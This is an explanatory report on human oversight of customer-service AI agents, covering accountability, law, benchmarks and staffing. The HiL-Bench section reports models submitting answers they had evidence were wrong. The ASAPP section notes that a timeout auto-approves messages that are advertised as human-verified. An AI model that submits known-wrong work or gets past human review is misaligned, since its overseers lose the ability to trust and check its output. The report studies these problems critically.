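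Limits can also do harm by making people reluctant to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave a wrong output alone if they doubt they could explain the override. IMDA, by contrast, suggests asking for a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Both points are reasonable, but for different powers. The duty manager should be able to pause refunds first and write one line about it afterwards, while someone who wants to pay out $5,000 can write the reason beforehand.

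### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves this if and only if four conditions hold.

- *Causal power.* The person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
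- *Self-control.* The person can decide on that action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

At 2.15 a.m. the duty manager could fail on any of the four. If nobody had given him a login, he would have no causal power, however well he understood the fault. A button that stopped new refund requests would hardly help if a background process kept repeating the failed ones. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of control a pseudo-option, because it only seems to make a difference. If the button worked but the engineer hadn't called him, he would lack epistemic access. If half the network was also down, he might not have the attention to spare.

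Companies can easily overlook fitting intentions because they tend to assume that their staff want the right thing. But if Marsh's bonus depended on the share of refunds the agent completes without staff, every pause would cost her money. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them.

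The first three conditions are also their definition of moral responsibility, so a person who lacks the power to affect an outcome is neither effective at preventing it nor responsible for it. That seems right for the duty manager on the night, but he might be responsible for not asking for a login in the weeks before.

These conditions are a philosophical proposal, and no experiment has tested whether overseers who meet all four prevent more errors. Terms such as "sufficient knowledge" are deliberately vague, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge. The conditions still work well as a checklist. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, reaches compatible conclusions and adds that satisfying work can make good intentions more likely. It acknowledges that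 a designer may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest from doing the job badly.

### Blame without control

An overseer without real authority may be unable to stop mistakes and still be blamed for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

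Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

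Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they made them with wrong information, in a control room that other people had designed, at a plant whose managers had put up with faulty equipment for weeks. An overseer's position is fairly similar. If the refund screen shows "failed" beside a payment that went through, and Marsh approves a second payment, the log will record her name and approval but probably nothing about the processor.

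*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to health care. In its example, a chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take, and the nurse whose job has become checking its advice is blamed for missing the mistake. Both works interpret a small number of cases, mostly famous disasters, so they show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people tend to judge this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. The first member was a person and the second was either a person or an AI system, and the story didn't show which of them was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave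 the first member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person.

The effect appeared even when participants imagined that they were the human involved. In the first study, they gave themselves an average of 48 points when they had worked with an AI and 41 when they had worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People think of an AI as acting within limits set by others, so they look for someone who could have chosen differently. The studies used imaginary cases and the team did not register its plans in advance, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain. But a manager investigating a failure may well be inclined from the start to blame the person.

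Limiting an overseer's options doesn't seem to shift responsibility to the AI or its developer. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a support system left overseers with six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers public bodies a test that companies could also use. People who are accountable for an outcome need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but have no discretion. A duty manager who is on the rota without a login is in that position, so the company should either give him a login or take his name off the rota.

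### What the company owes the customer

A customer who gets a wrong refund can bring a claim against the company without knowing who was on shift. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket each way and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but the airline refused. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and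 said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his much-quoted words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He rejected the argument because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

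The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed.

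Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what the tribunal took the tickets to have cost and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two fares in the decision actually add up to C$10 more than the total it used, so the award seems to be slightly too low.)

The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and its analysis of negligence is rather thin. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's comment on the case, notes that the airline gave no information about its chatbot. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the system and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Later cases are likely to look closely at this, according to the comment. The airline also seems not to have relied on any disclaimer on its website.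 However, the principle that a business is responsible for what its computers do is much older than this case, and an American court had already held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

In a negligence case, a properly equipped overseer may help the company's defence, since it can show who kept the agent's information correct and how. That defence is weaker where the customer relies on a contract or consumer law. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids traders to mislead consumers and makes no exception for traders who do it through software. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

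The Air Canada case also shows the value of being able to compensate a customer. By February 2023 a staff member had seen the chatbot's answer and agreed it was misleading. The decision does not show how much that person had the authority to pay. The airline said it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. Refunding about C$650 then would have cost less than the eventual order and avoided a year of dispute.

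### Rules on who must oversee the agent

The Air Canada ruling requires the company to pay, but not to assign anyone to oversight. The EU's AI Act requires that assignment for some systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these two articles, though the articles contain little about the overseer's intentions.

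Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary customer-service agent usually isn't one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the main high-risk areas. An agent that refunds a broadband bill falls outside these areas, but a bank's agent would fall within them if it assessed customers' creditworthiness, so a company has to look at what its agent does, not which department uses it. Software that manages the contact centre's own staff may also count, because the high-risk rules cover systems for allocating tasks to employees and evaluating their performance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The telecom company could therefore be legally required to assign an overseer to the software that plans Marsh's shifts, but not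 to the agent that pays refunds.

Neither article applies yet. The rules for the listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that regulation to 27 July 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 explains that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

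Some duties already cover ordinary service agents. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure that staff had enough of it. Neither duty gives an overseer any authority.

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, entitles customers to reach a person and bars the companies it covers from relying on automated answers alone. It applies to large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law would have helped Daniel Fisk Bennett, who spent days asking Meta's agent for a human, if he had been a Spanish customer of a company it covers. But reaching a person helps only if that person understands the problem and can do something about it.

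Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which is guidance and not law, goes into more detail about who does what inside a company. IMDA divides the work among four groups:

| Group | Main duties | Closest it comes to supplying operational facts |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation processes | They could require other departments to report events, but the list doesn't mention it |
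| Product teams | Design, test and monitor agents, and teach people to use them | Monitoring may reveal that something has changed |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set security guardrails and test the defences | Knowledge of attacks and weaknesses |
| Users, such as employees who work with the agent's output | Use agents responsibly, attend training and report problems | Reporting bugs or issues with the agent |

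None of the four groups has to tell the agent, or anyone in charge of it, about an outage or a wrong price. Users come closest, but their duty is to report problems with the agent, and a cut cable is a problem with the network. The engineers who know about the cable may not use the agent, in which case they belong to none of the groups. IMDA presents the division as an illustration, so a company can add a fifth group for departments that know about events that can make the agent's answers wrong.

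In the framework, IMDA also lists changes in the business context among the events that should trigger a review of an agent. A new price list could count as such a change, but a review would probably be too slow for a fault at 7.40 in the evening. IMDA says, too, that customers should know who is responsible for the agent and how to contact them if it malfunctions or the customer disagrees with a decision. Customers could then report a wrong price to a person instead of the agent that had just confirmed it.

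### What the overseer owes the company

After the company has paid the customer, it still has to decide separately what to hold its own staff accountable for. Air Canada owed Moffatt money regardless of which employee, if any, was responsible for the chatbot's wrong answer, and the tribunal did not name one. A company can be liable for a mistake that none of its employees could reasonably have prevented.

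In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a way to hold a person responsible without assuming that she is to blame. They think that watching an agent's every action defeats the purpose of having one, so the person in charge should do much of her work beforehand, by setting the agent's purposes, its limits and when it must ask for help. Afterwards she reads what it did and revises those terms. If harm follows, she is answerable, meaning that the people affected can fairly ask her to explain and justify how she set it up.

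In the refund case this person would be Foley, who answers for the workflow. She might justify the arrangement by showing that the processor's reports had been right for years and that checking every failed payment would have delayed thousands of refunds. Or she might accept that the rule was wrong but offer an excuse, for example that the processor had changed its reports without telling anyone. Either reply would clear her of blame. If an engineer had warned her about the reports in October and she had done nothing, she would have no good reply and would deserve the blame.

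Baum and colleagues call this answerability strict because it applies even if the person did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee at the time. Baum and colleagues reply, drawing on earlier work by Kiener, that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. Foley could not have known at 2 a.m. that refunds were going out twice, but she had had months to make repeated payments a checkpoint.

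This reply also gives no reason to hold someone answerable who never had an opportunity to take precautions. Marsh could be answerable for failing to read the shift notes, but not for a refund rule she had no power to change. Baum and colleagues would also hold the vendor answerable if the agent repeated a payment without a check, against Foley's instructions. They don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, so the vendor's failure would not excuse Foley if her own arrangements were also careless.

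The theory covers one person in charge of one or more agents, but not cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. It therefore doesn't exactly fit a company, where a refund agent has a workflow owner, an overseer, a deputy and a product team. The theory also leaves open who should compensate the customer. The difference between having to explain a mistake and being blamed for it may mean little to an employee whose manager also decides her pay, especially if managers lean towards blaming the human, as the loan experiments suggest.

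Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime for financial firms has some of the same features. A bank or insurer must set out in writing what each of its senior managers is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it has to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Because the manager must be at fault, the rule is less demanding than strict answerability. It also applies to people with real authority over budgets and systems. A shift supervisor like Marsh would not normally be a senior manager, and a telecom company is mostly outside the regime.

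Any company could borrow the written statement, though, and list each person's powers next to their duties. An inquiry into the duplicate refunds could then start with what each person knew at the time and could do about it. If the duty manager tried to pause refunds at 2.15 but had no login, Foley, not the duty manager, has to explain why the night cost $3,600 instead of $150.

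## How does a person's knowledge reach the agent in time?

A duty manager with a login and clear orders still needs a way to get what he knows into the text the agent works from. The five main routes differ in speed and in how many conversations they reach. The table applies each to the cut cable. The delays are rough estimates, except those for the question to a person, which follow one vendor's default time limits.

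| Route | Who acts | What the agent receives | Delay | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing entry in the knowledge base | Knowledge manager | A passage from the article, if the search finds it | Hours to weeks | The search misses it, or an older article contradicts it |
| Temporary notice with an expiry time | Overseer | One or two sentences in every relevant conversation | Minutes, once somebody has confirmed the fact | It stays in force too long |
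| Live data flag | Network engineer or a sensor | A value such as "fault: yes" when it looks up the line | Seconds after the entry, but weeks to build the connection | Nobody sets the flag |
| Question to a person behind the scenes | The agent asks and an employee answers | An answer for one conversation | Up to about six minutes | The agent doesn't ask |
| Takeover | An employee | Nothing | The length of the queue for staff | The knowledge helps only one customer |

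### Articles, notices and flags

A knowledge-base entry suits facts that will still be true next month. The knowledge manager writes an article, and the software adds it to an index, which it searches when a customer asks a question. The agent gets only the passages that most closely match the question, so an article that the search misses has no effect.

Even when the right article exists, agents often fail to find it or apply it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues) simulates customer support at a financial technology firm. The agent has to search a large collection of company documents, work out which policies apply, and take the right action during a live conversation. The best score on *τ³-Banking*, a results page from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models less than a point behind. The score doesn't separate failing to find a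 policy from misapplying it, but either would give the customer a wrong answer.

A temporary notice avoids the search. The overseer writes a sentence or two and sets which customers the notice covers and when it ends. The software then adds it to the agent's instructions for every conversation with those customers. For the cut cable, the notice might read: "Broadband is down in this district and no router will connect before midnight. Do not suggest a restart or book a technician. Ignore the line-status lookup for these customers."

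That notice needs its last sentence because the status system still shows a working network. Without it, the agent would have two conflicting facts and no way to choose between them. *Context Stewardship*, a February 2026 Stanford Law School essay on AI systems that combine data from several sources, lists stale data from one source contradicting current data from another among the ways such systems fail.

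Software should remove the notice when it expires, because people forget to after an emergency. But repairs often overrun, so the software should also ask the overseer shortly before the deadline whether the notice is still true. If nobody replies, it is usually better to let the notice lapse, because an ongoing fault will soon bring new complaints, whereas a leftover notice could mislead a few callers a day for weeks.

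With a live flag, nobody has to write anything for the agent. An engineer marks the fault in the log, or a sensor detects it, and the agent reads the flag whenever it looks up a customer's line. The flag disappears when the engineer closes the fault. However, the agent must look up the line before it recommends a restart, and the flag must closely match the affected area. If it covers the whole district when only three streets have lost service, the agent will tell people with broken routers to wait. A flag also contains no instructions, so it works best with a standing article that sets out the procedure for any outage, including whether to offer a credit.

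### Asking a person behind the scenes

ASAPP sells a customer-facing agent called GenerativeAgent, which can ask an employee a question while the customer waits. The product's documentation, *Human in the Loop*, calls this employee a human-in-the-loop agent, or HILA.

The company first defines the situations in which the agent should ask. In the documentation's example, a customer wants a promotional offer. After confirming that the account is valid, the agent sends a request with the type of help it needs and a question explaining why the customer is interested and in which product. The software turns this into a ticket and puts it in a special queue. The HILA sees the conversation, a summary, the customer's details if the customer has logged in, and a timer. She can answer, ask for more information from the customer, or transfer the conversation to a colleague. If she answers, the agent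 uses her answer to continue the conversation.

By default, the software waits 60 seconds for a HILA to take the ticket and 300 seconds for a reply. If either limit passes, the conversation goes to a member of staff. If the second clock starts when the first stops, a customer could wait about six minutes and then join another queue. Companies can change both limits.

ASAPP's *The new job description in CX* (2025), a blog post by the product manager responsible for this feature, lists the HILA's duties as including supplying information the system can't yet access, approving exceptions and authorising actions. She doesn't greet customers, write up conversations or own a case from start to finish. Her role is probably the closest to an overseer's in any vendor's product, but she waits for tickets. On the evening of the outage, she would get separate questions about individual customers, and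 each answer would go to only one conversation. After the third or fourth question, she ought to ask the overseer to put up a notice.

The company also has to anticipate when the agent will need help and give it a rule for asking. A rule such as "after two failed restarts, ask whether there is a fault in the area" would have worked well for the cable if the HILA knew about the fault or could reach an engineer within five minutes.

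ASAPP's *Getting from escalation to collaboration* distinguishes asking an employee for help from escalating, meaning handing over the whole conversation. Asking keeps the customer in the same conversation and takes less of the employee's time. But escalating is better when the facts concern one person and the stakes are high, as with the customer whose medical alarm depends on the line. The agent learns nothing from an escalation, so the next caller from the same street gets the old advice unless the employee also tells the overseer what she knows.

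ASAPP also offers a stricter arrangement, in which an employee reviews every message before the customer sees it. According to ASAPP's *Approver Mode*, the software approves a message automatically if the employee hasn't responded within 30 seconds, although a company can change this limit. ASAPP promises on the same page that customers "always receive a human-verified message", but no human has verified a message that the timeout approves. KFC Germany's anniversary message also got past a human check. A company that needs every message checked should find out whether the software can send the conversation to staff when an employee misses the deadline, instead of approving the message.

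### What a delay costs

In the earlier calculation, a caller in an unrecorded outage lost 14 units of value because the agent lacked one fact. Suppose the contact centre handles 400 conversations an hour that evening and the outage affects a quarter of them. The total loss is:

conversations per hour × share affected × loss per conversation × delay in hours

A notice that takes 90 minutes costs 400 × 0.25 × 14 × 1.5 = 2,100 units, and one that takes 10 minutes costs about 233. The formula assumes calls arrive evenly, but people tend to call soon after they lose their connection, so the first minutes probably cost more than the formula gives.

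A 90-minute delay usually builds up over several steps. Perhaps the engineers take 15 minutes to confirm the damage, another 30 pass before anyone thinks of the agent, the legal department takes 35 to approve the wording, and publishing takes 10. At 1,400 units an hour, the legal review accounts for about 817 units. The company could avoid most of that by approving a standard outage notice in advance, with blanks for the district and the time. A rule that engineers call the overseer at once would save up to 700 more.

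The overseer may hear a rumour of an outage before the engineers confirm it. As calculated earlier, announcing an outage is worthwhile only once its probability passes about 48%, so the overseer should usually wait for confirmation. A more cautious notice, such as "there may be a fault in this district, so do not book technicians yet", would do less harm if the rumour were wrong.

The same arithmetic helps a company decide whether to build a live flag. A flag that cuts the delay from ten minutes to one saves 210 units per outage, or 2,100 a year for a company with ten such outages. A company with only one a year can probably manage with notices.

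Leaving an outdated notice up can do more harm than a short delay in adding it. Suppose engineers repair the cable at midnight, and five people an hour then call from the district about faults of their own. If the notice stays up until 8 a.m., it misleads 40 callers. In the earlier example, a false outage notice loses 13 units per caller, so the total loss is 520 units, more than twice the loss from the ten-minute delay.

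### Do agents notice that they lack a fact?

A company can't write a rule for every situation in which its agent should ask for help, so it matters whether the agent recognises by itself that it lacks information. In April 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released HiL-Bench (Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark) to measure this.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They added 1,131 gaps, about 3.8 per task. Of these, 42% were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a task that asked for a count of "quick pit stops". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that named southern ones. Reviewers rejected any gap that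 an agent could close by guessing or searching. Without a way to ask, the reference models could pass no more than 5% of the time.

The agent gets a tool called ask_human, which sends its questions to another language model playing a knowledgeable colleague. That model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and gives the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

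Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the databases, but 11% when it didn't. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Ask-F1, the benchmark's measure of how well an agent asks, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

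Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap, precision is 3/5 = 0.6, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 0.8 but its precision is 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is only 0.145, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.44.

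The benchmark also reports Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. These are the results from the paper's May 2026 version:

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
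| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

A longer list in the same version puts GPT-5.5 highest, at 29% across both kinds of task.

These pass rates are low partly because each task has several gaps, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. An agent that catches each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, catches all four in a task only 14% of the time. Given three attempts, it catches all four at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. A customer's problem more often depends on a single missing fact, so the same agent would probably do better with customers.

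The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected missing information and instead built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked far more questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task compared with 1.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or making things up, even though the model could have asked. *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the benchmark by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), gives a figure of 45%, but that comes from runs in which the model had no way to ask. An agent that detected it was stuck and answered anyway would be especially frustrating in customer service, because a colleague could be waiting for a ticket that never arrives.

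Training can improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward. The model, Qwen3 32B, earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question with probability p of being relevant increases the reward on average when 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or when p is above one in four. A company whose engineers are expensive to interrupt could choose a larger penalty.

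Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in software tasks, which suggests that it learned something general about recognising when it needs help. Each field had only 30 test tasks, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

Instructions can also make a large difference, though not for every agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested complete coding products, including the instructions and tools around the model. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of tasks with its default settings and 53% after the researchers told it firmly that it must ask and gave it a dedicated tool for asking. Similar changes raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring missing answers from the existing code. A company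 that changes the model behind its customer-facing agent should therefore retest its escalation rules, since wording that made the old model ask may be much less effective with the new one.

### The current leaderboard

Scores have risen a great deal since the spring. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32.

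These are Pass@3 scores, not Ask-F1. The top score corresponds to exactly 239 of the 300 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.33 matches its overall pass rate of 4% in the paper, while its Ask-F1 is 28%.

The best models now find all the gaps and finish the job in about four out of five tasks. Comparing this with the 29% in the paper would overstate the progress, because some older models score higher on the current list than they did in May. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 24 to 38.33, so Scale probably changed the test or ran it again. Of the models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 now scores highest, at 41.67. Measured from that score, the top result has roughly doubled in seven months.

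Pass@3 also overstates how well an agent will serve customers, because a customer gets only one attempt. Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% over three attempts, so its success rate in a single attempt is somewhere between 41% and 80%. It would be 41% if all the tasks were equally hard for it, since 1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.8, and 80% if it solved some tasks every time and the others never.

Newer models aren't always better at this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.33, below its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33, compared with 39.67 for GPT-5.5. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the declines may be due to chance, but neither pair shows an improvement.

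### From coding tasks to customer service

HiL-Bench tests whether a model can distinguish questions it can answer by looking something up from questions only a person can answer. A customer-facing agent needs the same skill. If a customer asks to cancel "the new contract" and the account has two contracts from the same week, the agent should ask which one the customer means instead of canceling the first one it finds.

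Every planted gap in HiL-Bench leaves some trace, such as an undefined term or two conflicting instructions. The cut cable gave no such clue, because the agent's line-status lookup showed a healthy network on the evening of the outage. An agent with a perfect score on the benchmark could still have told callers to restart their routers.

Every task in HiL-Bench also has several gaps, so the agent always needs to ask, whereas in most customer conversations it already has what it needs. An agent that had learned to expect gaps might interrupt staff too often. If it asked one needless question in every ten of the 300 unaffected conversations an hour, employees would have to deal with 30 needless questions an hour on top of the useful ones. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague also knows every answer and never has to find an engineer.

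*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark, comes closer in one respect, because the agent and the customer see different facts. It simulates technical support at a mobile phone company. The agent can see and change the customer's account, while the customer, played by a language model, can check and adjust the phone. If mobile data isn't working abroad, the agent may have to switch on roaming for the account while the customer turns off airplane mode. The agent can find out about airplane mode only by asking the customer to check.

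In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks on average. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the phone directly, so much of the difficulty came from having to work through another person. Models have since improved greatly, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 99.3%.

The same Claude Opus 4.6 scores only 38.33 on HiL-Bench's current list. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the lower score is that the τ²-bench agent has a policy document that guides it through diagnosing common faults, so it doesn't have to realise by itself that something is missing. This is encouraging for companies that can write down which questions to ask, but a model that does well with a checklist may still miss a gap that the checklist doesn't cover.

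The customer in τ²-bench knows about the phone but would know nothing about a cable. *τ³-Bench*, a later release from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, adds the document-search tasks and a test of live voice conversations, but these don't fill that gap. A more relevant test would add an employee who sometimes knows about an outage that the agent can't find from the account or the phone. Most tasks should have no outage, and each question to the employee should carry a penalty for the agent. Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark described earlier, has an operator with hidden knowledge but no customers.

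### Facts the agent should not have

Information sent to the agent can quickly reach the customer. An employee replying to a ticket with a timer running can easily forget the fraud team's precaution of giving the agent an instruction without the reason. If the employee types "don't refund him, fraud is investigating", the secret is in the conversation. A good habit is to write only what the customer could safely read. For example, if a cyberattack causes an outage, the employee needs to state which services are down and until when, but not the cause.

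Some confidential facts aren't in any single source. Stanford Law School argues in an essay that companies approve an AI system's access to each source separately and overlook what the system can infer by combining them. In the essay's main example, an assistant infers a person's health condition from a medical appointment in their calendar, test results in their email and an insurance tier in their customer record. Nobody had authorised the assistant to draw that conclusion, although the company had authorised its access to all three sources.

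The telecom company's agent could do something similar. The account shows a medical alarm on the line, the call notes include a request to forward calls to a hospital ward, and the billing system shows two missed payments. If another person on the account calls about the bill, the agent might try to be kind and mention the customer's illness.

Reviewing every combination of sources soon becomes impossible. With n sources, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is 4 for three sources and 32,752 for fifteen. The essay therefore suggests limiting an agent to the sources it needs for a given task, even if the others aren't sensitive in themselves. It also proposes "inference boundary mapping", which means writing down before launch what the agent may and may not conclude from combined sources. For example, the telecom agent could use the medical alarm to prioritize a repair,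 but not in a conversation about debt. Technical staff would work out which inferences are possible, and legal and compliance staff would decide which are acceptable.

The essay's argument is plausible, but it relies on hypothetical examples, mostly about workplace assistants, and has no data on how often such inferences cause harm. The essay accepts that no review will foresee every such inference. Writing down a boundary doesn't stop a model from crossing it, so the company would still need to withhold some sources or check replies automatically. The proposal is part of a larger set of principles. Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026) describes that set as an ongoing research project that comes before the enforcement and litigation that could settle such questions. Companies can use the proposal for planning, but it isn't a legal standard.

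Contextual oversight tries to give an agent more information, but the overseer can often do this while still limiting the agent's sources, by passing on only a conclusion. For example, "No router in this district will connect before midnight" is enough for most callers. Access to the engineers' chat channel would supply the same fact, along with the name of the contractor who cut the cable and perhaps a list of vulnerable customers on the affected lines. However, an agent with only the conclusion would have to ask a person to answer a follow-up question, such as whether the landline still works.

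## How much can one person oversee, and for how long?

An overseer who answers an agent's questions while customers wait can deal with only so many of them. Robotics researchers studied the same limit when they wanted one person to supervise several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can handle:

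fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to restore its performance.

The same formula works for conversations. If each conversation can run alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of an overseer's time, she can handle (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 of them. While she helps with one, the other four continue, and she gets back to the first just as it needs her again. If conversations can run alone for 2 minutes, she can handle only (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2, though she works just as fast.

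Interaction time includes reading what has happened so far. If reading adds a minute to each intervention, fan-out drops from 5 to about 3.7 (11 ÷ 3). Attaching a good summary to each question can therefore save a lot of staff time.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that conversations need help one after another. If each of the five needs the overseer a fifth of the time, at random moments, two or more need her at once about 26% of the time. She also has no time left to call the engineers. Neglect time is harder to judge for an agent than for a robot. A stuck robot usually stops moving, but on the evening of the cut cable the agent kept talking fluently to callers it could not help.

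### Why average load is a poor guide

Contact centres usually estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which comes from the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the 1910s. Suppose λ requests arrive per hour, and c people can each answer μ of them per hour. The load is a = λ ÷ μ. The probability that a request has to wait, and the mean wait across all requests, are:

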